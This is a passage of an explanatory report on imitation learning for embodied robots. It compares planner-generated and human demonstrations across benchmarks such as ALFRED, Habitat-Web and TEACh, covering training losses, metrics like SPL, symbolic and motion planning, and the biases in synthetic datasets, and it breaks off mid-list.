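# Planner-Generated Demonstrations in Imitation Learning: What They Can and Cannot Teach Embodied Agents

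## Imitation learning and its sources of demonstrations

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent, the learner, acquires a skill by copying recorded examples from an expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, trace the simplest form of the method to the late 1980s and to ALVINN, a system that learned to turn camera images into driving commands. Early work assumed that the expert was a person, but Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis define the expert as any proficient agent, human or not.

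In research on embodied agents, which act through a real or simulated body, the expert is now often a computer program with full access to the simulator. Such a program can easily produce many demonstrations, but it solves the task using information that the learner will not have.

In ObjectGoal navigation (ObjectNav), a standard benchmark, a simulated robot starts at a random spot in an unfamiliar house and must find a given object, such as a mug. *Habitat-Web* (Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues, 2022) studied this task and a longer one in which the robot must also pick the mug up, find a counter and put the mug down on it. In the Habitat-Web version of ObjectNav, the robot has a colour and depth camera and a sensor for its position and heading relative to its starting point. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn left or right by 30 degrees, tilt the camera up or down by 30 degrees,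 or stop. It succeeds if, within 500 steps, it stops no more than a metre from the target, at a place from which it could see the target by turning.

In this example, the *state* is everything true of the simulated world at one moment, including the walls, the robot's position, and the mug behind the kettle. An *observation* is what reaches the robot's sensors, such as a view of a hallway with two doors. An *action* is one of the six moves. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot has observed to its next action. A *demonstration* (or trajectory) is a recorded sequence of what an expert observed and did while completing the task. The task has *partial observability* because the robot must act while seeing only a small part of the state. A single view of the hallway does not show which rooms the robot has already searched, so policies for such tasks usually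 include a memory, typically a recurrent network that keeps a summary of past observations.

### Behaviour cloning

The most direct way to get from demonstrations to a policy is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning with the observation as input and the expert's action as the correct label. Take a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $N$ demonstrations, of which number $k$ has $T_k$ steps. Training looks for the weights that make this loss as small as possible:

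$$L(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k}\bigl[-\log \pi_\theta(a_{k,t}\mid o_{k,t})\bigr]$$

Here $o_{k,t}$ and $a_{k,t}$ are the observation and the expert's action at step $t$ of demonstration $k$. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) derives the formula by maximizing the probability the policy assigns to the expert's recorded actions. If the steps are treated as independent, this probability is a product of one probability per step. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign turns maximization into minimization. The independence assumption is made for convenience, since consecutive steps of a walk through a house depend on each other.

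If a policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, the loss for that step is about 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Minimising the sum therefore pushes the network to put high probability on the expert's action at every recorded step, since the loss is largest when the network is confident in a different action.

In a long corridor, the expert's action is "forward" dozens of times in a row, so a network can do well by repeating its last action. Ramrakhya and colleagues correct for this with *inflection weighting*, which gives extra weight to the steps where the expert's action changes. The weight is the total number of actions divided by the number of changes, so in a dataset of 1,000 actions with 200 changes, each change gets a weight of five. This emphasizes decisions, but the loss still measures agreement with the expert.

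The loss measures how well the policy's actions match the expert's, not whether the robot reaches the mug. Human ObjectNav demonstrations in Habitat-Web average 243 steps. If a policy agrees with the expert on the first 242 but then keeps walking when it should stop beside the target, the loss registers one bad prediction in 243, yet the robot fails the episode because success depends on the stop. Conversely, a policy that would pass the dining table on the left, where the expert passed it on the right, is penalized even if both ways lead to the mug. *PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to Habitat-Web, describes the weakness as an emphasis on "imitating actions not accomplishing their goals". The loss is also computed only in situations the expert encountered, which leaves out the ones the learner's own errors will lead to (the problem of covariate shift).

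Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a numerical reward that does depend on the outcome. But if the reward comes only on success, an untrained robot receives almost no reward, because random wandering hardly ever ends beside the mug. More detailed rewards do not always help. For the pick-up-and-place task, Ramrakhya and colleagues built a reward with six terms, including bonuses for exploring, for first seeing the object and for grabbing it, but after 100 million steps of training the agent had not completed the task once. Many projects therefore clone first and then use reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, which trains the cloned policy further on a reward, so the demonstrations still determine where that training starts.

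### People, planners and scripts

Demonstrations come from people, from planners and from scripted experts.

Habitat-Web collected demonstrations through a web browser. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the robot's first-person view and steered it with the keyboard. Demonstrations for robot arms usually come from teleoperation, in which a person controls a real or simulated robot directly, often through a purpose-built rig. *TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021) used two people for each recording. The Commander knew which household chore to complete, and the Follower moved the simulated robot and asked questions by text chat.

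A planner is an algorithm that searches a model of the world for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In navigation, the usual planner is the shortest-path expert, which is given the target's position and takes the shortest route to it.

A scripted expert is a hand-written program that performs the task by fixed rules, with or without search. One example is frontier exploration, in which the program keeps moving to the edge of the area seen so far until the target comes into view. In practice, experts often combine planning with scripted rules. For the mug task, Habitat-Web's machine expert followed shortest paths between rooms, then switched to hand-written rules for facing the object and grabbing it. This report uses "planner demonstration" for the output of either a planner or a script.

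The sources differ in what information the expert has. *Privileged information* means facts that the expert uses and the learner will not have when it acts, such as a full map of the house or the mug's coordinates. A shortest-path expert depends on it completely. The Mechanical Turk workers had none; they saw only the colour image, without the depth and position readings that the learner receives. Some human data does include privileged information, however. In TEACh, the Commander could look up where objects were and tell the Follower that the bread was in the fridge. A learner that copies the Follower also needs the chat messages, because some of the Follower's moves depend on them. When the learner lacks the information behind an action, even its best possible copy can perform worse than the expert. This shortfall is called the imitation gap.

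### Success rate and SPL

Since the training loss does not measure task completion, researchers test the finished policy separately, usually in houses absent from the training data. The *success rate* is the share of test episodes in which the agent completes the task. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended counting an episode as a success only if the agent signals that it has finished, so that an agent that passes the target by chance gets no credit.

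The same working group proposed the standard measure of efficiency, success weighted by path length, or SPL. A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores

$$\frac{\ell}{\max(p,\ell)}$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal and $p$ is the length of the path the agent took. SPL is the average score over all test episodes. The maximum in the denominator keeps any single score from rising above 1. For ObjectNav, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, specify that the shortest path runs to the nearest object of the right kind, so a robot that ignores a mug in the next room and finds another upstairs succeeds with a low score.

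Suppose the robot looks for a mug three times:

| Episode | Shortest path | Path taken | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 m | 10 m | success | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| 2 | 6 m | 15 m | success | 6/15 = 0.4 |
| 3 | 10 m | 10 m | reaches the mug, never stops | 0 |

The success rate is two in three, or 67%. SPL is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0)/3 = 0.4, which papers often print as 40%.

In search tasks, SPL compares an agent's path with the route of someone who already knows where the target object is. People searching Habitat-Web's validation houses succeeded 93.7% of the time with an SPL of only 42.5%, below the 50% that Anderson and colleagues had expected to mark good performance in unfamiliar surroundings. Most of the lost efficiency presumably came from having to look for the object. A low SPL with a high success rate therefore does not indicate incompetence, and a planner's near-perfect SPL is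 mostly due to privileged information.

Batra and colleagues list further defects in SPL. A robot that travels 30 metres and stops just outside the permitted radius scores zero, the same as one that never moves. SPL does not penalise turning on the spot, and *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that it does not penalise pausing either. A detour of a given length also lowers the score less on a long route than on a short one, so SPL figures from different datasets are not comparable.

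### The cost of human data

The case for planners starts with the time and money that human demonstrations require. Ramrakhya and colleagues report in the PIRLNav paper that Habitat-Web's 80,000 ObjectNav demonstrations took roughly 2,894 hours of human steering and 50,000 dollars. That is only about 130 seconds and 63 cents per demonstration, but the expense recurs whenever the houses change. When a better collection of scanned homes appeared within months, the PIRLNav team recorded 77,000 new demonstrations to use it, which took another 2,378 hours.

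Demonstrations of richer tasks cost far more. Padmakumar and colleagues spent 105,000 dollars on 4,365 TEACh sessions, or about 24 dollars each. Only 3,320 sessions succeeded, which raises the cost per usable recording to about 32 dollars, some fifty times the Habitat-Web figure. Each session needed two workers, paid well above the usual Mechanical Turk rate, and the chores were long. Preparing breakfast, for example, took the Follower 295 actions on average. Some sessions failed for reasons that had little to do with skill: connections dropped, partners stopped responding, and the simulator made objects hard to put down.

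Physical robots are slower still. Ramrakhya and colleagues estimated that the actions people performed in a browser for their two Habitat-Web datasets would have taken 22,600 hours on a real robot. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of an hour of teleoperated robot-arm data at 290 dollars in North America for labour alone, and cites a quote of 117 dollars in China.

The PIRLNav paper calls shortest-path and frontier-exploration data "free", which is nearly true inside an existing simulator but less so when the data has to prepare a robot for the real world. In Zhang and colleagues' system, an AI coding agent reconstructs a task in simulation and writes a scripted expert for it, and a video model then makes the recordings look like camera footage. Setting up a task costs about $26, and each further episode costs $0.80. An hour of data costs $107 in total, less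 than 10% below the Chinese quote.

The clearer advantage of automatic generation is that it can scale by adding processors rather than people. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports that teleoperation yielded 150 demonstrations in two hours of operator time, or about 48 seconds each. The automatic pipeline produced 2,000 in two and a half hours, with about a minute of human effort. That total includes about 25 minutes of initial processing, after which each episode took 3.6 seconds to generate on a single graphics processor. A second processor would roughly double the output without a second operator.

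*MolmoB0T* (2026) is at the far end of this scale. It used scripted motion planners to generate 1.7 million demonstrations of robots grasping, placing and opening things. A policy trained on them, without any real-world data, succeeded in 79.2% of pick-and-place trials on a physical arm, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, which had learned from more than 10,000 hours of real-world data. Part of that lead came from the newer model. The older π0 architecture, trained on the same planner data, reached 46.5%, which was still ahead of π0.5 but by much less.

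Despite results like this, Habitat-Web gives reason not to choose an expert on price alone. Every shortest path in its machine-generated dataset ended at the right object, but the policy cloned from those paths rarely found the right object itself. Even a flawless expert can therefore be a poor one to copy. Its usefulness depends on which properties of its behaviour remain when a learner that knows less and makes more mistakes copies it.

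## How a planner produces a demonstration

A generator of planner demonstrations repeats one loop thousands or millions of times:

1. Pick a scene and a goal, and put the robot and the objects in random starting positions.
2. Read the true state of the scene from the simulator.
3. Write that state as symbols, such as "the potato is on the table".
4. Search for a sequence of symbolic steps that reaches the goal.
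5. Turn each symbolic step into low-level actions.
6. Execute the actions, saving the robot's camera view and its action at every step.
7. Check whether the goal now holds, and keep or discard the episode.

Some generators skip steps. Walking to a mug in a house where nothing moves takes only a route-finder, with no symbolic planning. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of household chores with written instructions, needed the whole loop. Its agents act in AI2-THOR, the simulator that TEACh later used to record people, where they can slice, heat, cool and wash things. A plan therefore has to track what has happened to each object as well as where the robot is.

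### Setting up the kitchen

An ALFRED task starts as a few parameters, for example the task type "heat and place", the object "potato", the destination "counter top" and a specific kitchen. The benchmark has seven task types: moving one object, moving two, moving a stack, cleaning, heating, cooling, and examining something under a lamp. It has 120 rooms, with 30 each of kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms.

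The generator favours whatever the dataset has least of. If apples already outnumber plungers, the next task is more likely to involve a plunger. Without this correction, a learner might do fairly well by ignoring the instruction and doing the most common chore.

Shridhar and colleagues ended up with 2,685 combinations of parameters. They made three demonstrations of each, with new starting positions for the robot and the objects in each one, for a total of 8,055 demonstrations averaging about 50 actions. They chose the objects' starting positions using some common-sense rules, so a fork can start in a drawer but an apple cannot.

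### Writing the problem as symbols

Next, the generator reads the room's contents from the simulator and writes them in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for planning problems, introduced in 1998. According to its manual, *PDDL*, the language should express "only the physics of a domain", meaning which actions exist and what they change. Including advice on how to search for a plan requires an extension to the language.

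A stripped-down version of the potato problem could look like this:

```
(:objects  potato - item
           sink table microwave counter - place)

(:init     (robot-at sink) (on potato table) (hand-empty))

(:action heat
  :parameters   (?x - item)
  :precondition (and (robot-at microwave) (holding ?x))
  :effect       (hot ?x))

(:goal     (and (hot potato) (on potato counter)))
```

The *objects* are everything the planner can reason about, and *init* lists the facts that hold at the start. An *action* has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards. The `?x` stands for any item, so the same action would also heat an egg. Effects can also make facts false. For example, picking up the potato removes both `(hand-empty)` and `(on potato table)`.

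Each symbol needs a rule that connects it to the simulator. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang et al., 2026), a benchmark for safe robot manipulation, defines its symbols as yes-or-no tests on physical quantities such as contacts and object positions. Checking that the potato is on the table therefore requires no image recognition or input from the robot's camera.

As Shridhar and colleagues point out, their planner treats the room as fully observable and has perfect knowledge of how actions work. That knowledge covers only what the symbols represent. The sketch above, for example, doesn't include the potato's shape or how much room the microwave door needs to open.

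### Searching for a plan

With three more actions of the same form (go, pick up and put down), a planner can find this plan:

```
1  go        sink -> table
2  pick-up   potato
3  go        table -> microwave
4  heat      potato
5  go        microwave -> counter
6  put-down  potato on counter
```

The planner searches forward from the initial facts. At the sink, the robot can only go somewhere else, because the preconditions of the other actions do not hold. Each possible move leads to a new set of facts, which allows further actions, and the search continues until the goal holds.

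Planning with symbols keeps this search small. Shridhar and colleagues count 12 possible low-level actions at each of about 50 steps, or more than 10<sup>53</sup> sequences, whereas the symbolic plan has six steps with a few options at each. A real kitchen has many more objects than the sketch, however, so the planner still needs a way to identify promising moves.

ALFRED's planner, a program called FF, estimates how many steps remain to the goal by solving an easier problem in which no fact ever becomes false, so a robot that has visited the table counts as being at the table forever. From the sink, the easier version of the potato problem takes six steps. After the robot moves to the table, it takes five, so FF counts the move as progress.

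The estimate can mislead the planner. Going to the counter first also reduces the count to five, because the robot will need to be there eventually and, in the easy version, never leaves it. A planner that accepts the first improvement it finds may therefore walk to the counter needlessly before fetching the potato. *Running FF*, Linköping University's guide to the program, confirms that the program's plans are not always the shortest possible. Shridhar and colleagues say their demonstrations are not always the shortest possible either, but describe them as generally efficient because the robot takes the shortest path between stops and never explores.

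### From plan to recording

The generator next expands each symbolic step into actions the robot can perform. "Go" becomes a shortest path of forward moves, turns and camera tilts across a grid of floor positions. "Heat" becomes eight actions: open the microwave, put the potato in, close the door, switch the microwave on, switch it off, open the door, take the potato out and close the door again. The robot holds the potato before and after, so the symbolic action can leave out the steps in between.

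The simulator renders the view from the robot's camera as the robot moves, and the generator saves each image with the action that followed. For actions on objects, it also saves a mask of the object's pixels. ALFRED's 8,055 demonstrations contain 428,322 image-action pairs.

Because the planner has privileged information, the robot in the potato example turns away from the sink and walks straight to the right table, even if the potato has not yet appeared in any image. The recording does not include the reason for the turn.

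Rendering takes computing time, much of which is wasted if the episode fails. *InternVLA-M1* (2025), which used 244,000 synthetic pick-and-place demonstrations, reduces this waste by separating the physics from the rendering. A generator can then simulate the motion first and render only the successful attempts.

The last step is to check that the final state meets the goal, which for the potato means a hot potato resting on a counter. Shridhar and colleagues then replay every successful demonstration through the interface that learners use, to make sure that copying the actions exactly would succeed there too.

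### SPOC's scripted experts

For tasks with fewer stages, a script can replace the symbolic search. In *SPOC*, Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained a one-armed wheeled robot to find objects, pick them up and visit every room of a house. They generated nearly 200,000 houses and wrote three basic experts, all of which read exact positions from the simulator.

The navigation expert uses a navigation mesh, a map that divides the floor into connected patches where the robot's body fits. Among the objects that satisfy the instruction, the expert picks the one with the shortest path and guides the robot along it. The robot can only move in steps of 20 centimetres and turn by 6 or 30 degrees, so it follows the path approximately. If it gets stuck, the expert computes a new path. On arrival, the robot turns until the object is near the centre of its camera image, then signals that it has finished.

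The arm expert works by iterative distance reduction. It compares the position of the gripper with that of the object and keeps choosing moves that shrink the gap. The order is fixed:

1. Raise the arm to the object's height.
2. Turn the wrist away from the robot's body.
3. Extend the arm until it is as far out as the object.
4. Turn the wrist towards the object.
5. Lower the arm until the gripper touches the object.
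6. Close the gripper.
7. Lift slightly.

The arm moves 2 or 10 centimetres at a time. If the object is 37 centimetres further out than the gripper, three long moves and three short ones leave a gap of one centimetre, which is close enough because the simulated grasp succeeds within six centimetres. The script can also repeat a pick-up, either after a failed grasp or at random with a probability of 20%, so that the data contains some small corrections.

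For room visits, the expert treats the house as a network of rooms connected by doors and explores it by depth-first search. It keeps entering unvisited rooms and turns back only at a dead end. If the hall leads to a kitchen and a bedroom, and the kitchen leads to a pantry, it could visit the kitchen, then the pantry, and return through the hall to reach the bedroom. The robot goes to the centre of each room, signals that the room has been visited, and gives a final signal after the last one.

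### Finding a path for an arm

SPOC's arm mostly moves up, down, in and out, so a fixed script is enough. An arm with seven joints that has to reach around a jar on a crowded shelf needs a motion planner.

Seven joint angles describe the arm's posture completely, so each posture is a point in a seven-dimensional space. Some of those points put the elbow through the shelf. Mapping the whole forbidden region is impractical, but a program can quickly test whether any single posture collides with something. Sampling-based motion planners rely on many such tests. A well-known example is the rapidly-exploring random tree, which Steven LaValle introduced in 1998:

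1. Start a tree that contains only the arm's current posture.
2. Draw a random posture.
3. Find the posture in the tree that is closest to it, and take a small step from there towards the random one.
4. If the step causes no collision, add the new posture to the tree.
5. Repeat until the tree reaches the goal posture, then follow the branch back to the start.

Most randomly sampled configurations land in regions the planner's search tree has not reached, so the tree spreads through the free space and around obstacles. The resulting path is usually jagged, and planners commonly smooth it by replacing stretches with straight shortcuts. Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same problem can produce paths that pass an obstacle on opposite sides.

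If a path exists, the chance that a sampling-based planner finds it approaches certainty as the number of samples grows. But the planner cannot prove that no path exists. In practice it stops after a time limit, so a failure may only mean that the path runs through a narrow gap that the samples missed.

Motion planning can also be part of the symbolic search. In the planning toolkit documented in Learning and Intelligent Systems' *II) Operators*, the PDDL action for picking up an object takes a grasp and an arm trajectory as parameters, along with the object itself. Samplers or optimisers propose values for the grasp and trajectory, and the action's preconditions exclude unsafe approaches. The robot therefore never receives a plan that seems valid symbolically but for which the planner found no safe motion.

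Several recent generators use trajectory optimisation instead of a random tree. The optimiser starts from rough guesses at a whole trajectory and adjusts them until they are smooth and free of collisions. *MolmoB0T* does this for its mobile two-armed robot with the program cuRobo, using 64 starting guesses for the final posture and four for the trajectory. For a single arm fixed in place, *MolmoB0T* uses a simpler method that computes the joint angles for a few key poses, such as one just above the object, and moves the arm between them.

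Peng and colleagues found that planning a whole task as one motion often gave "feasible but unnatural trajectories", which avoid collisions but can be strange to copy. They instead write a skeleton for each type of task and let the planner fill in each segment. A skeleton might be a free movement to a point near the object followed by a straight approach.

### Generators in 2026

*SimVLA* (Baik and Lee, 2026) used scripted skills and cuRobo to generate about 200,000 demonstrations for robots that move around a kitchen while using their arms. The data covers 35 tasks in 100 generated houses and amounts to 2,778 hours, or about 50 seconds per demonstration. Each task is a short program made of skills. For "put the mug in the sink", the robot searches for the mug, drives to it and grasps it, then searches for the sink, drives there and places the mug. Once someone has written the program, the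 generator can run it with other layouts, objects and robots.

*Qwen-VLA* (2026) reached a much larger scale by leaving out the simulated physics and the images. Its generator samples target positions for a robot's gripper, plans a collision-free path between them and pairs the motion with a written description. This produced about 7.2 million trajectories of roughly seven seconds each, or more than 14,000 hours in total. *Qwen-VLA* used them to train the part of the model that produces movements before that part received any images. This data can teach a model how a phrase relates to a motion, but not how to locate an object in a camera image.

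*MolmoB0T* gives the most detailed cost figures. Its generator produced about 260 successful demonstrations per GPU-hour, and the full set took about 6,500 GPU-hours. At commercial rental prices, that is one or two cents per demonstration and $2 to $5 per hour of robot data, far below the price of teleoperation. The estimate covers only computing, not the work of writing the experts and building the scenes.

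### Labels at no extra cost

A simulator can supply exact labels that would be slow or impossible for people to produce. Object masks are the simplest case, because the simulator already records which object each pixel belongs to. Baik and Lee also turned the simulator's records into about a million questions and answers about where objects are, how they relate to each other and how far the task has progressed. Annotating real recordings this way would have required a lot of processing afterwards.

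The plan shows where one subgoal ends and the next begins. ALFRED's demonstrations, all generated by a planner, have 7.5 subgoals on average, such as walking to the knife or heating the potato. Shridhar and colleagues used these boundaries to divide each video into segments, then paid Mechanical Turk workers to describe every segment. The workers wrote all of ALFRED's instructions, 25,743 sets in total, with at least three for each demonstration.

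A generator can make unlimited new demonstrations, and it can also replay an old one to record depth or higher-resolution images. According to ALFRED's *Frequently Asked Questions*, replaying the recorded actions and masks completes the task more than 99% of the time. The rare failures come from small random variations in the simulator.

Finally, a planner can label new situations on request. If a half-trained robot enters the wrong room, the planner can start from there and compute what the robot should do next. DAgger relies on this ability, since it is a training method in which the learner acts and the expert labels the situations it reaches. In *RoboAgent*, Xu, Zheng and Mu (2026) let their model attempt household tasks, then used the simulator's records to work out corrected answers for many of its intermediate decisions, including those in failed attempts.

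How hard it is to produce such labels depends on the task. In pure navigation, the planner only has to compute another shortest path. In ALFRED, it has to solve a new planning problem, which may have no solution. Shridhar and colleagues give the example of a learner that slices the only apple in the kitchen when the task was to wash a whole apple and put it in the fridge. No sequence of actions can undo that, so the planner can't provide a correct next action as a label.

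### The episodes that disappear

Shridhar and colleagues abandon an episode if FF finds no plan or if any action fails during execution, for example because the robot walks into a wall or opens a door onto itself. According to the notes accompanying ALFRED's generator, users should expect "a lot of failed executions".

Discarding failures keeps bad examples out of the data, but it also changes which problems the data contains. Suppose the PDDL description doesn't include the space a fridge door needs to open. The planner will then produce the same plan for a spacious kitchen and a cramped one. The plan works in the spacious kitchen, so the generator keeps that episode. In the cramped one, the door hits the robot and the generator discards the episode, although a person would have stepped back. The remaining episodes all come from rooms where the planner's simplified model was accurate enough.

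The effect can be large even when the planner solves most problems. If half of all kitchens are spacious, with a 90% success rate, and half are cramped, with a 30% success rate, then every 100 attempts produce 45 successes in spacious kitchens and 15 in cramped ones, so cramped kitchens make up only a quarter of the data. Success rates in *MolmoB0T* vary about as much between tasks. Its experts succeed in about 80% of attempts at picking up an object with the fixed arm, but in only about 25% of attempts at opening drawers, cabinets and the like with the mobile robot. A generator can correct an imbalance between tasks by making more attempts at the harder one, but correcting an imbalance within a task is more difficult because someone first has to work out what the failed attempts have in common.

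Some of the selection happens before any planning. Ehsani and colleagues accept an object as a target only if it is no more than 1.1 metres above the floor and not too small, and if the simulator can compute a path to it. The height limit matters little because it matches the highest point their robot can reach. The path requirement matters more because it means the learner never sees a request it should give up on.

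Other tasks never enter the data because the simulator models them poorly. *InternData-A1* (2025), another large synthetic dataset for robot arms, gives tying shoelaces and threading a needle as examples. People controlling a robot in the same simulator would face the same limit, so the planner is not the cause.

Checking only the final state can also miss unwanted behaviour. A robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the counter still passes if the hot potato ends up in the right place. Peng and colleagues therefore check safety rules at every step and keep a demonstration only if the robot completes the task without breaking a rule. They released 8,000 demonstrations selected this way, 40 for each of 200 tasks.

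Ordinary test scores do not reveal the missing problems if the test tasks come from the same generator as the training tasks. Shridhar and colleagues divided one pool of planner demonstrations into ALFRED's training, validation and test sets, so even the test rooms that a learner has never seen contain only tasks that FF could plan and the simulated robot could carry out without a failed action.

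## How human play differs from a planner's path

Habitat-Web provides the cleanest comparison. Ramrakhya and colleagues recorded people and a shortest-path expert searching for objects with the same simulated robot and six actions, but only the expert knew where the target was.

| Measure | People | Shortest-path expert |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 80,217 | 114,165 |
| Average steps | 243 | 67 |
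| Success within 500 steps | 88.9% | 100% |
| SPL | 39.9% | 94.9% |
| Floor covered | 17.9% | 4.6% |
| Area seen | 67.7% | 33.2% |

The success figures understate people's ability. Workers had no time limit, and the website accepted a recording only if it ended near the target. The 11.1% of recordings counted as failures were those longer than 500 steps.

These long recordings also count as zero in the SPL average. Without them, the human average rises to about 45%, so people still typically walked more than twice as far as necessary. The planner scores slightly below 100%, presumably because the robot's fixed steps and turns only approximate the shortest path.

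The last two rows describe how much of the house the robot explored. For floor coverage, Ramrakhya and colleagues divided each house into cubes 2.5 metres on a side and calculated the share the robot entered. For the area seen, they projected the camera's field of view onto a map at every step and added up the walkable area it covered. They computed both measures on a subset of 1,000 episodes.

People took 3.6 times as many steps as the planner, covered 3.9 times as much floor, and saw twice as much of the house. Floor coverage increased slightly more than the step count, so the extra steps mostly took people to new places.

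Both datasets have almost the same mix of actions, about two-thirds forward moves and one-third turns. People tilted the camera less than twice per demonstration on average, and the planner almost never did. The forward moves add up to about 40 metres per human demonstration and 11 metres per planner demonstration. Most of what makes human play different is where people choose to walk and turn, which a count of actions doesn't measure.

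### What people do with the extra steps

In one of the Habitat-Web recordings, a person looking for a plant peeks into several rooms and loops around a dining table. The shortest path to the same plant includes none of this. To find out how common such behaviour is, Ramrakhya and colleagues examined 300 episodes from the validation houses:

- In 52% of episodes, the person saw at least three-quarters of the walkable area, which the team counted as an exhaustive search.
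- In 14%, the person peeked into a room, going back to the previous room after about ten steps.
- In 5%, the person stood still and turned left and right to look around.
- In 24%, the person made a beeline for the target, with ten forward moves in a row near the end.

Human play most resembles a planner demonstration once the person sees the target and walks straight to it. By then, the person has roughly the information that the planner had from the start. The person peeks and turns beforehand to get that information.

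The gap is similar in the longer task of finding an object and carrying it to a named place. People averaged 932 steps with an SPL of 21.2%, while the planner averaged 342 steps with an SPL of 90.9%. People also doubled back by walking backwards, which the planner could not do. This was often sensible because the robot turned only five degrees at a time in this task. Turning around took 36 actions, so backing out of a dead end could be quicker.

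### ALFRED and TEACh

Human and planner demonstrations differ in other ways on household chores, but the comparison is less controlled. In the same simulator, ALFRED's planner demonstrations average about 50 actions, while TEACh's human Followers average 131.8.

Most of that difference could come from the tasks. TEACh includes whole meals, while ALFRED's most complicated chores are things like heating one object and putting it away. Padmakumar and colleagues report that watering a plant took 52 actions on average and making coffee took 55, both close to the ALFRED mean, while making a salad took 206. TEACh Followers could also step sideways and pour liquids, which ALFRED's robot cannot do. Since nobody ran ALFRED's planner on TEACh's tasks, the step counts don't show how much longer people take to do the same chore.

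In one TEACh session, the Commander has to get all the tissue boxes onto a single side table but doesn't realise that the boxes must share a table. The Commander gives the wrong instructions and then changes them, so the Follower carries boxes to places where they can't stay. In another session, the Follower prepares the vegetables for a salad before being asked but forgets to put the salad on a plate. ALFRED's planner never makes such mistakes, because it has the complete goal before it starts.

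In *DANLI* (2022), Zhang, Yang and colleagues compare the two datasets to explain why they did not test their TEACh agent on ALFRED. They point out that cooking in ALFRED always means using the microwave in the same way. In TEACh, a Follower can cook a potato slice in a microwave or a pan, and can boil a potato in a pot on the stove or in a bowl in the microwave. An agent that has learned only one routine will be stuck when the appliance it needs is missing or in use.

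The starting scenes differ too. According to Zhang and colleagues, the sink in ALFRED is always clear, so a robot can rinse a mug by putting it in and turning on the tap. In TEACh the sink may be full of dishes. Mugs in ALFRED are clean and empty unless the task is to wash one, but in TEACh they may be dirty or full of water.

We can conclude little about planners in general from these two differences. TEACh got its cluttered rooms by randomising the simulator, and ALFRED's generator could have done the same. ALFRED's planner could also have been given several ways to cook. But it would still have needed some deliberate variation, because a planner that always picks the most efficient method will use the same one whenever the circumstances are similar. People vary their methods without being told to. For example, one TEACh pair washed a cloth in the bathroom sink when turning on the bathtub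 tap would have been quicker.

### Instructions and requests

People wrote the language in both datasets, but at different times. For ALFRED, Shridhar and colleagues showed workers a finished planner demonstration, then asked them to describe each segment as if instructing a "smart robot" and to summarize the whole task in a sentence.

Other workers then compared three descriptions of the same demonstration without seeing the video. If a majority picked one as the most different, the team discarded it and had someone write a new one. The rejected descriptions tended to contain real errors, such as "egg" for "potato" or "left" for "right". This made the instructions more reliable but removed the kind of mistake a household robot would have to deal with.

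The people who wrote the instructions had also seen how the task would end. An instruction such as "Walk to the coffee maker on the right" tells the learner where to go before the coffee maker is in view, so some of the planner's privileged information reaches the learner through the instructions. ALFRED is useful for learning how people describe an action they have just watched, but it contains no examples of someone asking for an object without knowing where it is.

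In TEACh, the two participants write their messages during the task. A successful session has 13.7 messages on average, with about six words per message from the Commander and four from the Follower. Some Commanders give only the goal ("can you make me a coffee please?"), while others give one step at a time, such as taking a dirty mug out of the fridge and washing it. Because either person can type at any moment, an answer sometimes appears before the question it seems to answer.

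Unlike an instruction written afterwards, such a dialogue shows when the Follower needs help, what the Commander forgets to mention and how the two sort out misunderstandings. In several sessions the Commander helps with a practical problem, for example by suggesting that the Follower clear the sink when a mug won't fit.

The study's instructions and interface shaped these conversations, so they are not a natural sample of how people talk to robots. Padmakumar and colleagues told Followers to open with "What should I do today?" and to ask for an object's location before looking for it. They told Commanders to give the steps of a long task one at a time. The Commander's screen also described each step in ready-made sentences that people could easily copy. TEACh is therefore better evidence of how people clear up a misunderstanding than of how much detail they would give unprompted.

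The dialogue was hard for early models to use. Padmakumar and colleagues adapted the Episodic Transformer, a network built for ALFRED that predicts the next action from language, images and past actions. Their first test, Execution from Dialogue History, cuts each session into pieces. The network receives the conversation and actions so far, and must produce the changes that the human Follower made next, which takes about 20 actions on average. In rooms absent from the training data, the results were:

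| Model | Success |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 1.9% |
| Language only | 2.0% |
| Images only | 4.2% |
| Best version with both | 5.7% |

The conversation added only about 1.5 percentage points to the network's performance from images alone. A harder test, Trajectory from Dialogue, supplies the whole conversation at once and requires the network to carry out the entire session. The network succeeded in 0.17% of cases in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 8.6% in unfamiliar ALFRED rooms.

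Padmakumar and colleagues also tried starting from weights trained on ALFRED's planner demonstrations. This made no statistically significant difference, so the network seems to have learned little from the planner data that it could use with people. Besides human play, the low scores may reflect TEACh's longer tasks and smaller training set, which has 1,482 sessions compared with 21,023 annotated examples in ALFRED.

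### Can a solver reverse-engineer the planner?

Zhang and colleagues had another reason for choosing TEACh over ALFRED. They call it a "known issue" that a system can solve a planner-made dataset by reverse-engineering the process that generated it. They write that TEACh avoids this problem because people produced it. They offer no experiment to support either claim, but systems built for ALFRED can be used to check the first.

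ALFRED's planner produces much the same sequence of subgoals for every task of a given type. A solver could therefore infer the generator's parameters from the instruction and fill in the sequence.

Min, Chaplot and colleagues (2021), in *FILM*, did almost exactly that. Their agent uses one language model to classify an instruction as one of ALFRED's seven task types. Further models then predict four details: the object, its destination, any movable container such as a cup, and whether the object needs slicing. The training data includes the correct answer for each. For "clean and place", the agent fills in this template:

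1. Pick up the object.
2. Put it in the sink.
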